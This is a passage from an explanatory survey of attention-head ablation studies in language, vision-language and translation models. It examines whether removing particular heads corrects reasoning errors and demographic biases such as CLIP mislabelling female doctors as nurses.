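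When Studdiford and Lupyan zero-ablated growing numbers of content-sensitive heads, the model's average logit difference and the match between its answers and people's both fell more than when they removed random heads. Removing content-sensitive heads should have improved performance if they mainly supplied wrong answers. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the match with people's answers less than removing random heads did.

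Depth may explain part of the difference from random heads, since the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers and the random heads were not layer-matched. Nothing suggests that the content-sensitive heads were harmful overall. The sensitivity to content that causes the model's error about stew probably helps it with problems where the details matter.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much such comparisons depend on the model. It mean-ablates 8 to 64 heads at a time, grouped by their role in solving logic problems. In Qwen3, ablating these heads lowered accuracy much more than ablating random heads without such roles. In Mistral, ablating random heads also lowered accuracy greatly, so a drop there reveals little about what the selected heads do.

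### When a gain on one task is a loss on another

Whether a head supports the right answer or a rival one can depend on how researchers score the task. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums that were consistently off by one, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The answer that fits the pattern is 7. After 16 examples, Google's Gemma-2 9B gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time.

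Ye and colleagues traced the extra step to six heads in later layers, which attend to the earlier answers and add the shift. They ablated these heads by replacing their outputs with those from a matching prompt in which all the example sums were ordinary, rather than with zeros or means. Off-by-one accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

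A researcher who scored only ordinary addition on these prompts would conclude that the six heads were harmful and that removing them made the model perfect. The replacement outputs may have contributed to that result, because they came from a prompt full of ordinary sums and could favour the ordinary answer. Mean ablation over prompts with many different shifts would test whether removing the signal is enough to produce the same result.

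Together, the heads also promote one answer and suppress another. When Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to a prompt that repeated a digit, head 39.7 raised the logit of the next digit up. Head 24.9, which has a smaller effect on the off-by-one task, lowered the logit of the original digit. Single heads can usefully be described as promoting a rival answer or suppressing the leading one, but one mechanism can include both kinds.

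The same six heads contributed to other altered versions of standard tasks, such as shifting each letter in a simple cipher or answering a multiple-choice question with the letter after the correct one. Replacing the heads' outputs made the model worse at these tasks and more likely to give the standard answer.

Addition in base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7, shows both effects in one task. The model seems to compute the base-10 sum and then sometimes adjust it. Some sums need no adjustment because the answer is written the same way in both bases. Ye and colleagues tested 100 prompts that need the adjustment and 100 that don't.

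| Example in base 8 | Ordinary sum | Right answers, full model | Right answers, six heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | 93 | 100 |
| 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | 14 | 0 |
| 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | 16 | 0 |

Replacing the heads' outputs corrected all seven errors on sums that needed no adjustment, but turned every right answer into a wrong one on sums that needed it. Accuracy over the 300 prompts fell from 41% to 33%. The same ablation would have looked like an improvement on a test set that contained only sums like 60 + 16.

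## Removing heads linked to demographic bias

A stereotype can help a model on some inputs and mislead it on others, much as the habit of giving the ordinary sum did in base-8 addition. Suppose a model has to name people's occupations from photos, and one of its heads raises the score of "nurse" whenever the photo shows a woman. The head helps with female nurses and hurts with female doctors. If the photos include enough female doctors whom the model would otherwise recognize, removing the head should make the model both fairer and more accurate. (The belief-bias explanation of GPT-2 Medium's syllogisms has the same form.)

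Researchers have tested this idea most directly on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with text. CLIP converts a photo and each possible caption into vectors, then picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the photo's. The photo's vector is a sum of contributions from heads and MLPs, so each head raises or lowers every caption's score, much as heads in GPT-2 small raise or lower logits.

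Mean ablation replaces such a head's output with its average, which can still favor one label. Suppose the head adds 0.5 to the score of "nurse" on photos of women and subtracts 0.1 on photos of men. With equal numbers of men and women, the ablated head adds 0.2 on every photo. If the rest of the model scores "doctor" 0.3 above "nurse" on a photo of a female doctor, the ablation corrects an error, changing a 0.2 lead for "nurse" into a 0.1 lead for "doctor". But if the rest of the model scores "doctor" only 0.1 above "nurse" on a photo of a male doctor, "doctor" leads by 0.2 before the ablation and "nurse" wrongly leads by 0.1 afterward. The ablation can therefore narrow the gap between men and women by correcting errors for one group or by adding errors for the other.

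### Biased heads in GPT-2 and BERT

The search for such heads began with language models. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. One head at a time, they replaced the head's activation with its activation on a contrasting sentence and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the stereotyped reading. The heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers.

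In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) used a similar method on GPT-2 small with prompts like "The nurse said that", which the model tends to continue with "she". Three search methods agreed on five of their top ten heads. Most of the heads they found were in the last layers rather than the middle ones, so which heads look biased evidently depends on the test sentences.

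Chintam and colleagues retrained these heads instead of ablating them. For each search, they retrained only the ten heads it identified, using text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. In a test that pairs a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, the best of these models preferred the more stereotyped sentence 55% of the time, down from 58% (50% would mean no overall preference). Retraining ten random heads brought no such improvement. On a second bias test the gains were marginal, and the retrained models were worse at predicting general text.

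In *Bias A-head?*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023) removed attention heads from the language model BERT. Their main bias measure, SEAT, compares how close words like "emotional" are to feminine and to masculine words in the model's final layer. They ranked all 144 heads by how much slightly weakening each one would lower this score, then zeroed some of them.

| Heads zeroed in BERT | Bias score (SEAT) | Error in predicting text (pseudo-perplexity) |
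|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| Three ranked most biased | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| Three ranked least biased | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| Three random heads | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with a positive ranking score | 1.21 | 5.75 |

Zeroing the top three heads also barely changed BERT's results on nine language-understanding tasks. But Yang and colleagues had used SEAT to choose the heads, so a lower SEAT score was unsurprising. They therefore repeated the test with a different measure, based on the probabilities BERT gives to "he" and "she". Zeroing the top ten heads reduced the score for the stereotype linking men with math and women with the arts from 1.23 to 0.86, but the career-and-family score stayed at 1.39 and the science-and-arts score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 0.99.

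Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, were more skeptical. They trained BERT to predict occupations from short biographies and then ablated heads. For rare occupations with a strong gender imbalance, fairness depended considerably on which heads were removed, but different heads mattered when they trained the model again. They advise against ablating the heads linked to unfairness, because it could seriously harm performance. However, each ablation removed the head with a given number from every layer, and these heads have nothing in common but their number, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of any single head.

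### Misleading backgrounds in CLIP

The first large gains came from removing heads linked to a non-demographic cue. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced TextSpan, an algorithm that labels a head with short descriptions. It searches a pool of about 3,500 descriptions for those that best capture how the head's output varies between images. Some heads specialized in colors, shapes, numbers of objects or locations.

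Gandelsman and colleagues tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of composite images that put water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often mistakes a water bird on land for a land bird. The researchers mean-ablated the direct contributions of all the heads they had labeled as location heads, and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model was least accurate. For comparison, they ablated five random sets of ten heads and reported the best result.

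| Heads mean-ablated | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Best of five random sets | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads worked better than removing random ones in all three models, but removing one random set still raised ViT-L/14's accuracy by ten points. A researcher who had tried only that set might have mistaken a chance result for a real finding.

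Average accuracy on Waterbirds rose along with accuracy on the hardest group when Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated the TextSpan approach as a baseline in *Debiasing CLIP*. In ViT-L/14, the average went from 72.3% to 78.5%. On a second test, with many kinds of animals on backgrounds that make them hard for CLIP to classify, removing information about the background in the same way lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 62.5%.

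Yeo and colleagues also studied gender, using generated images of men and women in 177 occupations. They looked for heads that contributed more to CLIP's errors than to its correct answers in the most biased occupations. They chose the heads using 25 occupations and tested the effect of removing them on the other 152. In ViT-L/14, the average gap in accuracy between images of men and women fell from 12.9 to 9.8 points, and in the ten most biased occupations it fell from 54.7 to 18.0.

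That method combined mean ablation with strengthening the heads that best distinguished the occupations. Yeo and colleagues report that ablation by itself was less effective. They tested it alone on searches for photos of, say, a "smart" or "criminal" person, where one gender can dominate the results. Their measure of this skew fell from 31.3 to 16.8 in the smallest model, but only from 30.1 to 26.2 and from 13.3 to 12.0 in the two larger ones. For gender, they report only gaps and skews, so these results don't show whether CLIP also became more accurate overall.

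### Four heads out of 384

A study from March 2026 reports both. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, examined a ViT-L/14 model with 24 layers of 16 heads. Its task was to sort 25,416 photos of people into 42 occupations. (They describe their work as the first to locate demographic bias in individual parts of such a model, but Yeo and colleagues had done so the year before.)

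To find candidate heads, they wrote five phrases for each occupation and each demographic group, such as "woman" and "feminine face", and averaged the text vectors of each set of five. They then averaged each head's output over all photos of an occupation and measured how similar this average was to the text vectors. A head became a candidate if, for at least one occupation, its average output matched one demographic group better than the next closest group by a set margin, and its similarity to the occupation itself exceeded a low threshold.

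Four heads passed the test for gender: two in layer 21, one in layer 22 and one in the last layer, 23. Yasser and colleagues mean-ablated these heads by replacing each one's direct contribution to a photo's vector with its average over all the photos. They compared the result with ten layer-matched random controls.

Their measure of bias is Cramér's $V$. For two genders it is

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}}$$

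where $N$ is the number of photos and $\chi^2$ measures how far the predictions for men and women depart from a common distribution. $V$ is 0 when CLIP predicts each occupation equally often for both genders, and 1 when the prediction completely reveals the person's gender.

| Heads mean-ablated | Accuracy | Gender bias ($V$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| The four gender-linked heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
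| Four random heads from the same layers | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |

Bias fell by 5% of its original value, and CLIP labeled about 107 more photos correctly. The ablation changed only the heads' terms in the final sum, so later heads could not compensate the way the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

The overall value of $V$ is hard to interpret. Yasser and colleagues describe it as an average over the 19 occupations with a significant gender difference. Yet only two occupations have a value above 0.381 (nurse, at 0.450, and doctor, at 0.399), and the fifth highest is 0.255, so the average must be below 0.381. The figure may come from pooling all the photos. If so, it would partly reflect the gender balance of the photos in each occupation, because even a perfect classifier would predict "nurse" more often for women if more of the nurses were women.

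Results for single occupations avoid this problem. Doctors are the clearest case. The unmodified model labeled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

| People in the photos | Right before ablation | Right after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Female doctors (179) | 13.4% | 29.6% |
| Male doctors (180) | 37.2% | 38.3% |
| Female craftspeople (158) | 31.6% | 41.1% |
| Male craftspeople (598) | 41.5% | 38.6% |

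With all four heads ablated, CLIP recognized 53 female doctors instead of 24 and did slightly better on male doctors too, as expected if the heads had been making CLIP more likely to label female doctors as nurses. Most of the effect came from head 4 of the last layer. Ablating that head alone raised the share of female doctors labeled correctly to 26.3%. Much of the bias remained, since CLIP still labeled 55.3% of female doctors as nurses after all four heads were ablated.

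For craftspeople, the gap between the percentages of men and women labeled correctly shrank from about ten points to under three, and reversed direction. The model labeled 15 more women correctly but 17 fewer men, so it became fairer on this occupation without becoming more accurate.

Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points. Before the ablation, CLIP had recognized 83.1% of female nurses and 44.9% of male nurses. The heads that contributed to its errors on female doctors had presumably helped it recognize female nurses. Of the 19 occupations with a significant gender difference, 11 improved, seven got worse and one stayed the same. Yasser and colleagues conclude that mean ablation is useful for diagnosing bias but is not a way to remove it, because it can shift the errors onto other people.

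The same procedure had almost no effect on age bias. Ablating three age-linked heads changed $V$ from 0.224 to 0.222 and accuracy from 64.30% to 64.50%. CLIP recognized 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older guards, the largest age gap for any occupation. The ablation did not change the figure for older guards, and it slightly raised $V$ for that occupation. There were only 29 older guards, so a small effect would have been hard to detect. Age bias may depend on many heads at once, or the method may be poor at finding the heads responsible. Yasser and colleagues do not rule out either explanation.

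### How much of the accuracy gain did the search build in?

The two thresholds determine which heads are candidates, and Yasser and colleagues chose them by trying 2,400 combinations. For each combination, they ablated every head that passed and measured bias and accuracy on the full set of photos. Among the combinations that did not lower accuracy, they kept the one with the lowest bias. The search therefore required that accuracy not decline, and the final results come from the same photos.

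They acknowledge the risk of circularity and give three replies. First, the search selected thresholds rather than heads, and the similarity scores used for the selection didn't depend on any ablation results. Second, ablating random heads from the same layers didn't reduce bias. Third, two kinds of evidence didn't depend on the search's objective: TextSpan gave the last-layer head descriptions such as "A photo of a woman", and the corrected photos of female doctors mostly moved to the right occupation.

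The first reply is only partly convincing. Each pair of thresholds selects a set of heads, so searching over thresholds also means searching over sets of heads, though far fewer than all possible sets. The random control doesn't fully address the objection either, because the random sets didn't go through a search. A fairer control would apply the same search to shuffled similarity scores.

Even so, the reduction in bias is too large to attribute easily to the search. The reduction is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random sets, while the best of 2,400 independent random sets would typically be about 3.5 standard deviations better than average.

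The accuracy gain is much less certain, because the accuracy is about two standard deviations above the average for random sets. If the accuracies of random sets follow a normal distribution, about 30% of the sets would meet the search's condition by matching or beating the unmodified model. About 6% of those would reach 64.72% or more. These figures are rough because the standard deviation comes from only ten random sets. A gain this large is therefore unusual but not remarkable for heads with no particular effect on accuracy.

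There is good evidence that these heads carry gender information that affects CLIP's predictions and leads to wrong predictions about female doctors. The evidence that removing them makes CLIP more accurate overall is weak. The obvious next test is to choose the thresholds on half of the photos and measure both effects on the other half.

### An audit of bias heads in chat models

For language models that write free-form answers, even the link between the chosen heads and bias is in doubt. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, November 2026) audits a method called DiffHeads on two open chat models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method instructs a model to play a role that encourages it to pick a group, then asks it questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and as fair if it declines or hedges. The method scores each head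 on how strongly it contributes during unfair answers and, separately, during fair ones. It then zeroes the heads that rank high for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

Alam first checked whether the bias scores might simply reflect answer length, since declining to pick a group takes many more words than picking one. The correlations seemed to confirm this. Across all heads, the bias scores had a correlation of −0.950 with scores for long answers in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, and several further checks supported this explanation.

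Alam then showed that this explanation was wrong. He asked Qwen the same questions with added instructions to answer at length or in one short sentence, which produced long unfair answers and short fair ones. Among the short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score of the ten selected heads. Across all the answers, the best predictor was the prompt Qwen had received, one of four, which explained 64% of the variation.

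Among the short answers, the score did correlate with the fairness label (0.69). But for 59 of the 60 answers, the answer was unfair if it named a social group and not unfair if it didn't. This is partly true by definition, since an answer has to name a group to count as unfair. These data therefore can't show whether the heads carry a stereotype or just help the model name a group.

Alam then zeroed the selected heads and asked each model 80 new questions. The original method doesn't specify which layer supplies the reference direction for its scores, so Alam tried two versions, which selected mostly different heads.

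| Model | Layer of the reference direction | Share of unfair answers before | Share after | Unclassifiable answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Last layer | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Qwen | Head's own layer | 0.762 | 0.873 | 1 |
| Llama | Head's own layer | 0.708 | 0.795 | 7 |
| Llama | Last layer | 0.708 | 0.582 | 25 |

In the first three cases, the share of unfair answers rose, although the change was statistically clear only in the second. In the fourth, the share fell by 0.127, but 25 of the 80 answers were unclassifiable, and Alam excluded the result because the ablation had broken the model's output. The share counts only answers that are clearly fair or unfair, so it can fall when unfair answers turn into nonsense. The reported rates are consistent with unfair answers falling from 51 to 32, while fair answers rose only from 21 to 23.

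Broken text can also be mistaken for a fair answer. In an earlier test on Qwen, removing one random set of heads seemed to turn 19 unfair answers into fair ones. Fourteen of the 19 contained faults such as doubled words, and the apparent improvement disappeared when Alam excluded all the faulty answers.

As controls, Alam zeroed ten random sets of heads in each model, matched by layer to the selected heads. Excluding the sets that broke the output, the share of unfair answers ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 in Qwen and from 0.603 to 0.886 in Llama. Comparison with a single random set could therefore have made the selected heads look helpful, harmful or irrelevant, depending on the set. Alam also ablated a different set of heads as a positive control. This produced a clear and repeatable effect, so the experiment could detect one.

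The role-play instruction affected the unfairness rate far more than the selected heads did. On another set of questions, Qwen picked a group in 97% of its answers when the instruction told it to choose and in 18% without the instruction.

The audit leaves open the possibility that bias can be located in attention heads, and Alam doesn't claim otherwise. The audit tested one method in detail, on two compressed models, and used 60 questions to find the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original work. It also used zero ablation, which may be one reason some random sets damaged the text so badly. Mean ablation might have given a narrower range.

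The audit's results also don't carry over directly to CLIP. Yasser and colleagues chose heads by comparing their outputs with text descriptions, so the length and wording of answers didn't affect the choice. CLIP has to pick one of 42 occupations, so it can't produce an unclassifiable answer, and the random controls in the CLIP experiments varied very little. The audit does weaken claims about bias heads in language models when those claims rely on a judge's labels and a single random control.

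### Heads that counteract a masculine default

A head that responds to gender can also reduce bias. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, studied three open translation models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. English nouns like "housekeeper" don't show gender, but their Italian, French and Spanish translations usually do, so the model has to use a later "he" or "she" to choose the right form. When the researchers replaced the pronoun with "they", the models chose a masculine form 73–93% of the time.

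Manna and colleagues looked for heads that attend strongly to the pronoun when the model writes the article, such as the Italian "il" or "la", before the noun. They zeroed the top-ranked heads and counted how often the model's preferred article changed to the wrong gender. The table shows the results for Italian.

| Model | Heads zeroed | Feminine changed to masculine | Masculine changed to feminine |
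|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% |

The pattern was the same in French and Spanish, and zeroing up to 20 random heads changed little. Without the selected heads, the models often defaulted to the masculine form even though the sentence contained "she". Removing these heads made the translations more biased because they had carried the evidence that overrode this default.

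A search for heads that carry gender information could therefore select the heads that a fair translation needs. To distinguish these from heads that contribute to bias, researchers have to check whether the information a head carries is relevant to the task. In the translation task, the pronoun determines the right answer, whereas a doctor's gender has no bearing on the doctor's occupation.

The translation experiment included only sentences that the models had translated correctly, so ablation could introduce errors but not correct any, and the experiment can't show the net effect on accuracy. But this limit applies equally to both genders, so it doesn't explain why feminine forms changed so much more often than masculine ones. Forms that went against a stereotype also generally changed more often than forms that matched one.
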